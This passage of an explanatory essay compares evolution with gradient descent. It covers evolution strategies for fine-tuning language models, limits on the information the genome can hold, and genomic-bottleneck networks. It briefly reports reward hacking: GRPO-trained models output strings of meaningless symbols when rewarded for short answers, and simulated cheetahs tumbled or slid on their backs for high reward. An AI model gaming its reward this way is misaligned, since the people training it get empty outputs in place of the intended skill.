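3. If every mutation passed, the average move would be zero, because each mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite. The average move therefore comes entirely from the rejected mutations. For each parameter it equals −*β* times the average of (change × Δ*U*), counting only harmful mutations.
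4. Reversing a mutation flips the sign of both the change and Δ*U*, so their product stays the same. The harmful half therefore contributes half of the average over all mutations. Parameters mutate independently, so the cross terms cancel, and what remains is *σ*² times the parameter's own slope.

Each parameter therefore moves on average by −(*βσ*²/2) times its slope, which is gradient descent with a learning rate (step size) of *βσ*²/2. In the earlier single-neuron example, the slopes were −20 for *w* and −10 for *b*. With *σ* = 0.001 and *β* = 1, mutations raise *w* by 0.00001 and *b* by 0.000005 on average, in the same 2:1 ratio as the gradient. But a typical mutation changes *w* by 0.001, a hundred times as much, so the trend only shows up over many mutations.

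When *β* is infinite, the approximation in step 2 fails, but the average can be found directly. Only mutations that point downhill pass. Their sideways parts cancel, so the average movement is in the direction of steepest descent. Because mutations along that direction follow a bell curve, the average movement per trial, counting rejected mutations as zero, is *σ*/√(2π), or about 0.4*σ*, however steep the slope is. In the example, *w* rises by 0.00036 and *b* by 0.00018. This is gradient descent with a normalised gradient, which keeps the gradient's direction but discards its size.

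Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 90 parameters that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a deeper network with 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced. With finite *β*, single runs looked nothing like gradient descent, but their average still resembled it. With larger mutations, even the average diverged from gradient descent.

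The allowed mutation size shrinks as networks grow. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves for a related method that the mutation size *σ* must fall faster than one over the square root of the number of parameters for the average update to converge on the gradient. If a network has a million times as many parameters, the mutations to each parameter must therefore be more than a thousand times smaller.

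### From one network to a population

A new mutation in a species starts in one individual among many, and either spreads to all of them or dies out. Suppose that its chance of spreading rises smoothly with its effect on fitness. A small mutation's effect is its length times the slope of fitness in its direction, so mutations that point uphill spread slightly more often, while the sideways parts again cancel on average. Fitness takes the place of the loss, with the sign reversed. The argument needs several assumptions:

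- Fitness depends on the genome alone, in a way that does not change.
- The genome is a fixed number of continuously variable quantities.
- Mutations are vanishingly small and equally likely in every direction.
- Either each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one arises, or recombination (the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction) mixes genes so thoroughly that each mutation succeeds or fails by its own effect.

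Biologists have long used Russell Lande's 1979 equation, which does not require traits to vary equally in all directions. It calculates the change in a population's average traits by multiplying the slope of fitness by a table of how much the traits vary and how strongly they vary together. Suppose longer legs raise fitness and longer arms make no difference, but the genes that lengthen legs also lengthen arms by 80 per cent as much. Selection will then lengthen both. Fitness still rises, but not by the steepest route. Many training methods also rescale the gradient in this way, so unequal variation does not by itself distinguish evolution from training.

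### Where real evolution departs from the gradient

Discrete genomes weaken the equivalence less than one might expect, because the share of a population that carries a variant can change gradually even though a DNA letter cannot. Sewall Wright showed in the 1930s that, under simple conditions, selection changes this share in proportion to the slope of average fitness. The step size is largest when half the population carries the variant and falls to zero when nobody does. This hurts evolution's search because a lost variant stays lost until the same mutation happens again, whereas gradient descent can always bring a parameter back.

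Recombination makes evolution more like gradient descent. If ten useful mutations arise in ten asexual lineages, the lineages compete and most of the mutations disappear. In a sexual population, descendants can inherit all ten, so selection can add more information per generation. But a gradient step already combines useful changes to every parameter, so recombination removes a disadvantage of selection without giving it an advantage over training. Recombination can also do harm by separating mutations that help only in combination.

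**Changing environments** violate the proof's assumption of a fixed fitness landscape, especially when fitness depends on what other animals do. Male side-blotched lizards come in three types, each of which has an advantage over one of the others, so the most common type keeps changing in a repeating cycle. An arms race between predator and prey, however, can supply steadily harder problems and move a population off a mediocre peak. Self-play, in which a network trains against copies of itself, has the same benefits and risks, and it works with gradients.

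**Large mutations** break the equivalence, and they let evolution cross a gap where every small step is useless or harmful, like the one in the silent three-dial lock from the first section. But Ronald Fisher explained in 1930 why large random jumps rarely help complex organisms. If a population is some distance from the best combination of traits, and a random mutation is one-fifth as long as that distance, the mutation brings an organism with 100 independent traits closer about 16 per cent of the time. With 10,000 traits, the chance is about one in 10²³.

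Some large mutations are far from random, though. Duplicating a gene produces a second working copy that can change while the original keeps its function. Our red-green colour vision arose from the duplication of a gene for a light-sensitive pigment.

Changes to a network's layout have no gradient, because there is no network halfway between one with 100 neurons and one with 101. Whitelam and colleagues' result therefore excludes mutations that alter the layout. Evolution can search among layouts, learning rules and developmental programmes, which gradient training usually leaves to engineers, so it can reach designs that gradient descent on a fixed network can't. This advantage is smaller than it appears, because a connection of strength zero behaves like no connection, so a large network contains many smaller layouts that training can reach. Engineers can also search over designs and train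 each candidate by gradient descent.

**Selection for useful mutations** is the most disputed difference from gradient descent. Suppose the environment switches between two states every 1,000 generations, and each switch requires changes in several traits. One lineage has genes that alter those traits together and adapts in 100 generations, while another needs a separate mutation for each trait and takes 300. If a badly adapted animal has 5 per cent lower fitness, the first lineage has a 5 per cent advantage for 200 of every 1,000 generations, or 1 per cent on average. Selection would therefore favour genomes whose random mutations are more likely to be useful.

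Sceptics reply that this advantage arrives late, and that recombination soon separates the gene that made mutations more useful from those mutations. They think such genes usually spread because they have some immediate benefit. On a weaker version of the claim, which avoids part of this objection, a genome can drift into a more adaptable arrangement if the arrangement does too little harm for selection to remove it. Either way, the search becomes more efficient, but something similar happens in gradient training. As a network learns, its parameters come to affect its behaviour differently, so a step late in training can produce a useful change that the same step would not have produced at the start.

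### The price of not computing the gradient

Following the gradient on average is much less useful than knowing it. The difference is easy to calculate for an evolution strategy, which perturbs a network's parameters at random *N* times, weights each perturbation by how much it improved the score, and shifts the parameters by the weighted average.

Suppose the loss is linear, so the slopes are the same everywhere, and the network has *n* parameters. Each perturbation has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. Along the gradient, every trial contributes in the right direction, because a perturbation that went the wrong way gets a negative weight, so the contributions from *N* trials add up to about *N*. In each of the other *n* − 1 directions, the contributions have random signs and add up to only about √*N*, but the combined length across all these directions is about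 √(*Nn*).

The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With *N* trials and *n* parameters, it is about √(*N*/(*N* + *n*)). For 30 trials and a billion parameters, it is about 0.0002, an angle of 89.99 degrees. Even a cosine of 0.7 would take about as many trials as there are parameters. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derived almost the same expression for the squared cosine in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*.

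Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for the examples it uses, and a forward and a backward pass together take about as much compute as three forward passes. The evolution strategy uses 30 forward passes to estimate the gradient. On a linear loss, its step also makes only about 1/5,800 as much progress as a gradient step of the same length, so it needs about 58,000 times as much compute for the same progress. This ratio grows with the number of parameters. On smooth problems, therefore, gradient training makes progress faster than selection.

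Natural selection could not have set the strengths of our synapses directly, partly because the genome is too small. Another possible reason follows from the same formula. With about 10¹⁴ synapses in a brain, even a generation of a billion people would give a cosine of only 0.003.

### Thirty perturbations and billions of parameters

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026, first released in 2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used an evolution strategy with a population of 30 to fine-tune large language models of up to 14 billion parameters. By the calculation above, this should have been hopeless. Earlier applications used networks with a few million parameters at most, and many used populations of 10,000 or more.

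At each step, their method makes 30 copies of the model and adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.001 to every parameter of each copy. Each copy answers a set of questions, always choosing its most probable next token, so that differences in score come only from the parameters. The method rescales the 30 scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, uses them as weights to average the noise added to the copies, and adds a small multiple of that average to the original model's parameters. It never computes a gradient. To save memory, it stores only the random seed for each copy's noise and regenerates the noise when needed.

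The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The rival methods were PPO and GRPO, two forms of reinforcement learning in which the model samples answers and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. PPO trains a second network to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO compares several answers to the same question. Dr.GRPO is a modified GRPO. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. For GRPO, it shows the best of three variants for each model.

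| Model | Before | PPO | Best GRPO | Dr.GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
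| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outscored reinforcement learning with every model, even though Qiu and colleagues tuned the reinforcement learning separately for each model and kept the evolution strategy's settings the same throughout. But GRPO's results depend heavily on how it is programmed. On the smallest model, two variants scored 0.3 and 0.5 and another scored 13.0. That difference is bigger than the one between the best GRPO variant and the evolution strategy on every model except the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On mathematics, where other groups had already refined the reinforcement learning, neither method was clearly better. Three evolved models scored between 76.6 and 80.6 per cent on the MATH500 test, and three models trained by reinforcement learning scored between 78.0 and 80.6.

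These comparisons also leave out backpropagation's main strength, which is computing exact gradients. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has no slope, so PPO and GRPO must also estimate a gradient from sampled answers. In pretraining, backpropagation can compute an exact gradient from every token of text.

Hoy and colleagues independently compared the methods on four tasks, using a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. After 300 steps the evolution strategy led on all four, including by 78.6 per cent to 74.5 on Countdown and by 74.0 to 68.8 on mathematics. But it generated 1.8 million answers per task, with 30 copies each answering 200 questions at every step, whereas GRPO generated 32,000, with eight answers to each question on each of 20 passes. Generating an answer and training on it takes about four times as many operations as generating it alone, so the evolution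 strategy still used roughly 14 times as much computing.

### Why so few perturbations are enough

One explanation is that fine-tuning a pretrained model depends on only a few directions among its billions of parameters. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) restricted training to a small number of random directions. By adjusting only 200 numbers, they got the language model RoBERTa to 90 per cent of the performance it reaches when all its parameters are trained, on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a more extreme case, also from 2026, in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing just 13 parameters.

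If only 200 directions affect the score, the cosine measured within those directions is √(30/230), or 0.36. The other billion directions add a lot of movement but don't change the score. Liang, Song and colleagues argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) that the number of directions that matter does not grow in proportion to model size. They found that small populations still included improved models as model size rose from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

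But the method also works when none of the perturbed copies is an improvement. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026), from the laboratory that developed the method, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning on small Sudoku puzzles. For most of the run, all 30 copies did worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. Keeping only copies that beat the original would have produced no progress during that time.

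Random perturbations in a space with billions of dimensions all have almost exactly the same length, so the perturbed copies all lose about the same amount by moving away from a good position. The differences between their scores still show which directions are better. If the original scores 70 and the copies score between 58 and 62, with an average of 60, the method subtracts that average, which removes the shared loss of 10 points.

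The update is also much shorter than the perturbations. With the settings used on Countdown, averaging 30 perturbations and taking a small step moves the model about one-eleventh as far as a single perturbation does. The loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so if curvature takes 10 points off a perturbed copy's score, it takes less than 0.1 off the updated model's. Dailey and colleagues found that the gain per step levelled off at a population of about 30, because by then the sideways movement was doing little harm, even though it was still about 15,000 times as large as the useful movement. Smaller perturbations produced more copies that beat the original, but learning was slower because random quirks in the scores obscured the differences between directions.

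The harmless movement adds up over a long run. Hoy and colleagues found that the evolution strategy had changed the parameters about 90 to 100 times as much as GRPO had, and almost all of the extra movement matched a random walk. After training on four tasks in turn, the evolved model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had fallen from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while the GRPO model's had risen to 78.3. Liang and colleagues saw a related effect within a single task, where the reward often rose and then declined. They attribute this to drift that continues after the model has made the easy gains, and they saw the same decline in some GRPO runs.

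*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from the near-right angles that direct evolution strategies are "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, and proposes searching a small set of relevant directions instead. The drift and the lost knowledge support the claim that these strategies are unstable, but the results on Countdown and mathematics contradict the claim that they are ineffective.

*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) attributes much of the apparent need for 30 copies to the design of the reward and the rescaling. The paper points out that a population of one has worked when the reward measures the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Right-or-wrong grading gives less information per trial. Two perturbed copies often get the same number of questions right, which leaves nothing to learn from. If they differ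 by even one question, rescaling turns their scores into +1 and −1, as if the difference had been large.

### What a cloud of networks can find

The method of finite differences measures a gradient by nudging one parameter at a time. An evolution strategy with a huge population and tiny perturbations gives nearly the same answer. With larger perturbations, it instead improves the average score of networks scattered around the current one.

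The average can have a slope where the original score has none. Suppose a network has one parameter, currently 2, and scores 1 if the parameter is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The slope at 2 is zero, so gradient descent does not change the parameter. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2 per cent of them take the parameter above 3, and the weighted average moves it upwards. This works only if some perturbations reach the better region, and in a space with many relevant dimensions they may never reach it.

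The average also favours broad peaks over narrow ones, because small changes to the parameters of a network on a narrow peak make it perform much worse. Qiu and colleagues recount a 2018 demonstration by Joel Lehman and colleagues, who trained a network with nearly 167,000 parameters by an evolution strategy and by finite differences. The evolved networks were more robust to random changes in their parameters. Biologists call a similar effect "survival of the flattest". When mutations are frequent, a population on a broad, lower peak can displace one on a higher, narrow peak.

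Qiu and colleagues think this explains why the models they trained with an evolution strategy were less prone to exploit flaws in a reward. When they rewarded a model for short answers, GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for straying from the original model. The evolution strategy didn't, even without the penalty. The two methods do favour different solutions, though the penalty was enough to fix the problem in GRPO.

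### Starting from random numbers

Fine-tuning begins with a model that gradient descent has already trained on trillions of tokens, and that training may be why only a few directions matter. Pretraining from random weights is therefore a harder test. Sarkar and colleagues made it practical with a method called EGGROLL, which simplifies the perturbations. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. EGGROLL can perturb all of them using two lists of 4,096 random numbers, by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. This made training about a hundred times faster for models with billions of parameters when the populations were large.

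The perturbations are much less varied than fully random ones, but averaging many of them largely makes up for this. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the simplification increases the sampling noise by only 0.098 per cent at a width of 4,096. They also introduced a version that tests each perturbation once instead of in both directions. Given the same time, this version did better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 fine-tuning settings, with models of up to 14 billion parameters.

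Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, with populations from 2 to 1,048,576. The model calculated only in whole numbers, which is awkward for backpropagation because rounding leaves no slopes to follow. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, meaning it needed an average of 3.40 yes-or-no answers to identify each character. A transformer (the standard design for language models) trained by backpropagation reached 3.58.

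The comparison is weak evidence against backpropagation, because the two networks had different designs and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which does not suit transformers. Both results are also poor. The file-compression program gzip, which has no neural network, compresses a standard sample of Wikipedia to about 2.9 bits per byte.

Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining required large populations, unlike fine-tuning. A small population can be enough for an easy task. Dailey and colleagues used a population of 16 to train a 60,000-parameter network, starting from random numbers, to recognise handwritten digits. But nobody has shown that random search can pretrain a language model with about as much compute as gradient descent. The successes with 30 copies used models that had already done most of their learning through gradient descent.

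## How much could natural selection have written into the genome?

Evolution's contribution to a newborn's brain had to pass through DNA, so it depends on how much information the genome can store and how fast selection can add it.

### Too small for a list of connections

The human genome has about 3.2 billion pairs of DNA letters. Each position has four possible letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the genome can store at most 6.4 billion bits, or 800 megabytes. Only part of this seems to matter for survival. In *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, Peck and Waxman (2025) estimate that at least 7 per cent of the sequence is under purifying selection, meaning that small changes there usually lower fitness. At two bits per letter, that part holds about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes.

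A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses. Recording the strength of each on an eight-level scale would take three bits per synapse, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, which is 47,000 times the capacity of the whole genome. A complete list would also have to identify the neuron at the other end of each synapse. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, which brings the total to 40 bits per synapse and 4 × 10¹⁵ bits for the brain, over 600,000 times the genome's capacity.

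A genome can be large enough to specify every connection in a small nervous system. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), give the example of the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a genome of about 100 million letters. A table of every possible pair of its neurons has about 91,000 entries, so the genome has ample room to list the connections.

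Much of a human brain's wiring is probably accidental, since identical twins have different synapses and both have working brains. But even if only one synapse in a thousand mattered, a list of those synapses would still be 600 times too long to fit in the genome.

The figure of 56 megabytes is also uncertain. Peck and Waxman describe a model in which the effect of every DNA letter depends on all the others. In this model, a random genome of five million letters needs only about 17 beneficial mutations to reach a point where no single change can improve it. Every letter is then under purifying selection, so the usual count gives ten million bits, although selection has altered only one letter in 300,000. Real genes also interact, though less than this, so the count may be much too high. It could also miss some information. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance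 of information in evolution*, point out that DNA under no detectable selection could hold a lot of information if selection acts very weakly on many places at once.

### How fast can selection add information?

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit of about one bit per generation on the information that selection can add, which Worden first derived in 1995. If each couple has four offspring and the population stays the same size, only two of the four can replace their parents. Selection can at best choose the better half, which supplies one bit. With *N* offspring per couple, the limit is log₂(*N*/2), so 16 offspring would allow three bits. All of an animal's traits share this limit, including its immune system, limbs and brain. Worden counts only information that shows in the animals' traits. By this measure, a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more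 than an otherwise identical species in which half have blue eyes and half have brown.

The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. Random genomes with 100 million positions have about 50 million good ones, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the worse half of the population dies, the survivors average about 4,000 more good positions than the population did before. Recombination then mixes the survivors' genomes and restores the variation, so the next generation can make a similar gain. The gain is proportional to the standard deviation, and therefore to √*G*. Without recombination, competition between lineages limits the gain to about one bit per generation.

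Worden replies that fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and a brain circuit fails if its neurons connect to the wrong type of cell. Worden considers an innovation, such as a fish's organ for sensing electric fields, that needs 40 bits and raises fitness by 20 per cent. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at once is about one in 10¹², so the organ has to evolve in steps, perhaps ten of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 per cent. One animal in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and with a 2 per cent advantage its type needs about 130 generations to reach half the population. All ten steps take about 1,300 generations, so selection adds the 40 bits at about 0.03 bits per generation.

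This example assumes that the steps happen one after another, but recombination lets many variants spread during the same 130 generations, which is why MacKay's model is so fast. It also matters little whether small effects add or multiply, because multiplying by 1.01 twice is almost the same as adding 2 per cent. Worden's stronger objection is about components that are useless without each other. Worden accepts that neither the original proof nor the example is rigorous.

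Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound. They measure information by how much selection changes the probabilities of outcomes, compared with a population that evolves by mutation and chance alone. This information increases by at most *kNC* bits per generation, where *N* is the population size and *C* measures how unequal reproductive success is. *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents.

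The older limits lacked the factor *N* because they assumed strong selection, which gains less information per unit of *C*. In a population of 100, a new variant with no effect on fitness has a 1 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. Raising that chance to 100 per cent supplies log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. If only carriers of the variant can reproduce, it spreads in one generation, but *C* is also 6.6, so the population gains one bit per unit of *C*. Most of that selection only makes the variant spread faster, which adds no information about the outcome. Very weak selection can supply up to 100 bits per unit of *C*.

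Weak effects can also add up. Hledík and colleagues simulated 1,000 positions where the better variant raised fitness by 1 per cent. In a population of 40, chance often overrode this small advantage, and the better variant was present about two-thirds of the time instead of half. This amounts to 0.088 bits of information per position, or 88 bits across all 1,000.

### Two hundred million years of mammals

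The first mammals lived roughly 200 million years ago. If a generation lasted two years on average, there have been about 100 million generations since. The table applies each limit to that history. The figures in the third column ignore storage. For MacKay's limit, *G* is the 450 million bits under purifying selection.

| Limit | Bits per generation | Total over 100 million generations | Time to fill 450 million bits |
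|---|---|---|---|
| Worden, whole animal | 1 | 10⁸ | 900 million years |
| Worden, if the brain gets a tenth | 0.1 | 10⁷ | 9 billion years |
| Hledík and colleagues' human example | 600 | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 1.5 million years |
| MacKay | about 20,000 | 2 × 10¹² | tens of thousands of years |

If Worden is right, mammals have been limited more by how fast selection can add information to the genome than by how much the genome can store. Under the other two limits, selection could have filled the genome many times over. The 600-bit figure assumes an effective population of 10,000 and a modest *C* of 0.03. Hledík and colleagues think real evolution was probably slower than this, because some selection was strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains.

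Selection must also keep new mutations from erasing the information it has accumulated. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated that mammals could maintain at most 25 megabytes of information, but he withdrew the figure when a simulation did not confirm it. In another version of the simulation, halving the mutation rate quadrupled the information a population could maintain. Hledík and colleagues' formula gives the same relationship when selection is weak and mutation is frequent. They conclude that for typical populations, genome size or some other factor is probably a tighter limit than mutation.

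The choice of limit matters more for recent human evolution. Human brains grew rapidly over the last two million years, or 80,000 generations of 25 years. Worden's limit allows 80,000 bits for the whole body in that time, about ten kilobytes. A limit of 600 bits per generation would allow six megabytes. Worden concludes that we share about 99 per cent of our brain's design with other primates, and that our brains grew mainly by adding more of the same circuits. Both conclusions are much weaker if the higher limits are right.

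By any of these estimates, a newborn inherits very little information compared with what its ancestors experienced. So if evolution is a kind of pretraining, it can have preserved hardly any of that experience in detail.

### How a short code can describe a large brain

A rule for wiring a network can be much shorter than a list of its connections. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. More useful rules depend on cell types. Suppose a brain has 1,000 types of neuron, and the genome uses ten bits for each pair of types to specify how likely they are to connect and how strongly. The million pairs would need ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, which is within even Worden's estimate for the brain. Growing neurons can follow such rules because different types carry different molecules on their surfaces.

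The rules can also be based directly on genes. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a scheme from 2023 in which the strength of a connection depends on which genes are active in the two neurons. With ten genes, a table of 100 interactions can generate all million possible connections among 1,000 neurons, if we know which genes are active in each neuron.

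Repetition saves even more information. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists largely of similar modules, and doubling the number of modules takes hardly any extra information. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, using artificial networks built from a chain of identical modules. The networks read a stream of ones and zeros and had to report whether the most recent digits contained an odd number of ones. Each added module dealt with a longer stretch of digits, eventually more than 40.

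The modules were copies, but the connections between them still had to be learned. With 80 neurons per module, each junction between modules has 6,400 weights, and ordinary training adjusts all of them. Hamidi and colleagues instead trained a small network to generate the weights at every junction, so the number of trained parameters hardly grew as they added modules. The generated networks solved equally hard tasks. Their wiring was similar at every junction, and in modules of fewer than 60 neurons it withstood random changes better than directly trained wiring. However, some of the generating networks took a long time to start learning.

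The genome can save further space by specifying how to learn instead of what to know, as in the set-up view of evolution. Byrnes proposes that most of the cortex learns from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are older parts of the brain, contain innate circuits that produce rewards. A reward for sweetness needs little more than a connection from the sugar receptors on the tongue to a reward circuit. The animal can then learn where to find sugar.

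Marblestone, Wayne and Kording suggest that simple innate signals can start a longer chain of learning. A baby with a built-in tendency to watch things that make other things move will see a lot of hands. It can learn what hands look like from these examples, and then use hands to work out where people are looking.

### Innate behaviour in mammals

An innate response can also help an animal learn, as it does in newborn rabbits. A single chemical in their mother's milk makes them search for a nipple and grasp it without practice. Benoist Schaal and colleagues found that after pups were exposed to this chemical once together with an unfamiliar smell, they responded to the new smell too.

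Laboratory mice freeze when they smell a chemical from foxes, although neither they nor their recent ancestors have met a fox. In 2007 Ko Kobayakawa and colleagues genetically engineered mice to lack one group of smell-sensing neurons. These mice could still detect the smell and learn to avoid it, but they did not fear it innately. The innate fear therefore depended on a particular route from the nose into the brain, and wiring rules for a few cell types could specify that route.

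Burrowing in deer mice shows that a few genetic changes can alter a complicated inherited behaviour. In 2013 Jesse Weber and colleagues crossed a species that digs long burrows with an escape tunnel and a species that digs short, simple ones. They traced much of the difference in entrance-tunnel length to three regions of the genome, and the escape tunnel to one. Because both species already have brains and bodies that can dig, these regions make a small change to an existing system rather than containing a complete plan for a burrow.

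An experiment with fish shows that some innate abilities don't come from practice. Scientists blocked all activity in the animals' neurons throughout development. As soon as the activity returned, the fish could swim and respond correctly to what they saw (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*).

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

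Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability can pass through a genomic bottleneck by using a small network as the genome for a larger one. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, ten digits long in the simplest version. The genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Repeating this for every pair produces all the large network's weights.

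Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The large network trains on its task for a short time.
2. The genome network trains to reproduce the large network's new weights.
3. The genome network's output replaces those weights, and the cycle starts again.

For the image tasks, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated this cycle 500 times. The genome network is too small to memorise the weights, so it can only reproduce regularities in them. The table shows how well the newly built large networks recognised new images before any further training. Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

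| Task | Parameters in large network | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs of ten kinds of object | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Shuvaev and colleagues also shuffled the weights generated for the digit task. This kept the overall range of strengths the same, but the score fell to the level of guessing, so the ability depended on the wiring pattern. The method also worked on video games. In *BeamRider*, a shooting game, a network of 3.3 million parameters played almost as well from the start as a fully trained one, even at about 3,500-fold compression.

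The inherited weights gave the photograph network a head start but did not make it learn faster. Its score rose along the same curve as a network with random weights, starting from a later point. A head start can still matter for survival. In a simple model by Shuvaev and colleagues, it took several dozen generations for animals that performed well at birth to replace those that had to learn everything. The researchers note that this does not explain why many young mammals are helpless for so long.

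Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. A genome trained on handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on a similar task with pictures of clothing. A genome trained on photographs shortened the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying all the original weights shortened it as much, but the genome contained roughly a hundredth as many numbers. When only the first layer was transferred, the genome worked better than direct copying, and the network reached 50 per cent correct after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8. Transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights. The early layers seem to hold general features of images, while the last layers are specific to the original categories.

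The bottleneck also discouraged odd ways of moving. Simulated cheetahs with ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, which earned a high reward, while those with compressed networks ran normally. When gravity increased by half, the cheetahs with compressed networks ran badly at first but adapted much faster than the others, which first had to unlearn tumbling and sliding. The compressed networks were only 4.9 times smaller, so mild compression was enough to produce these effects.

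Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent, so their results do not show that selection is better than gradient descent. Their method also writes learned weights back into the genome, which biological inheritance cannot do. If a bottleneck helps, engineers can add one to ordinary training. The compression was far less than the 600,000-fold or more that a human brain would require. Neuron labels would only need to grow from ten binary digits to 37 for a brain of 10¹¹ neurons, but nobody has shown that a genome network could produce useful wiring at that scale.

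### Leaving some of the wiring to chance

Real development is partly random, so one genome can produce many different brains. Lachi and colleagues added this randomness to a later version of the bottleneck. The model's genome divides neurons into types and stores the average and spread of connection strengths for each pair of types. Development then draws the strength of each connection at random from that distribution.

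Random wiring did better than Shuvaev's kind of genome on digits and photographs at high compression, but worse at low compression. Leaving details to chance is most useful when the genome has no room to specify them. Performance fell sharply on two simulated walking tasks once the networks had fewer than about 16 cell types. Even without compression, networks with random wiring reached only about 75 per cent of the ordinary network's reward on one task and 45 per cent on the other.

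Random wiring also produced individuals with different strengths. Lachi and colleagues grew 100 networks from one genome to control a four-legged robot. Some were good on rough ground and others on stairs, and the two skills were unrelated. In an unpredictable environment, this variety makes it more likely that some members of a population will cope. On a separate walking task, the randomly wired networks also did better on average than a single network with every connection set to its average strength. This may be partly because training had optimised the randomly wired networks and not the average one.

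Lachi and colleagues trained their genomes by gradient descent, but selection can find such rules too. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* reports that Stöckl, Lang and Maass (2022) used an evolution strategy to search for connection probabilities between cell types. The resulting networks could perform basic computations and control movement without learning.

### Can so few bits make much difference?

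The part of the genome under purifying selection holds less than a millionth as many bytes as the text used to train Qwen3. That information could still explain why a child needs so many fewer words than Qwen3, because the value of information depends on how hard it would be to work out otherwise.

Suppose a learner must find the right rule among a trillion candidates, so that 40 bits of inherited information would identify it. An ideal learner could consider every candidate at once and always give the answer that most of them predict. Each mistake would rule out at least half of the remaining candidates, so the learner would make at most 40 mistakes, and inheriting the 40 bits would help it very little. A learner with limited computing power might have to test up to a trillion rules one by one, and the same 40 bits would let it skip that search.

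Gradient descent is somewhere between these two extremes, so the value of an inherited hint depends on how easily training would find the same rule. In an image network, for example, a few lines of code can apply the same small set of weights at every position, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture. The genome could contain many hints of this kind.

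If the brain's inherited advantage fits into a few megabytes, engineers could in principle add something equivalent to their training code. To find it, they would need to understand how the brain works or use a search that improves candidates step by step, because even ten million bits allow 2^10,000,000 combinations, far too many to try.

Humans may also inherit information from outside the genome. DNA does nothing without a cell, and an egg also contains proteins, other molecules and an internal layout. Earlier copies of the genome specified most of these molecules, so they add little independent information. Chemical marks on DNA can also affect how genes work, but mammals erase most of them between generations. Even if all roughly 28 million sites for the most common kind of mark passed on one bit each, they would add only 3.5 megabytes.

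Cloning tests more directly how much the rest of the egg contributes. Domestic cats have given birth to African wildcats after scientists put the nuclei of wildcat cells into domestic cat eggs. This works only between closely related species, so the egg must be able to use the DNA it receives. But the clones were wildcats, which means most of what distinguishes the two species came from the nucleus.

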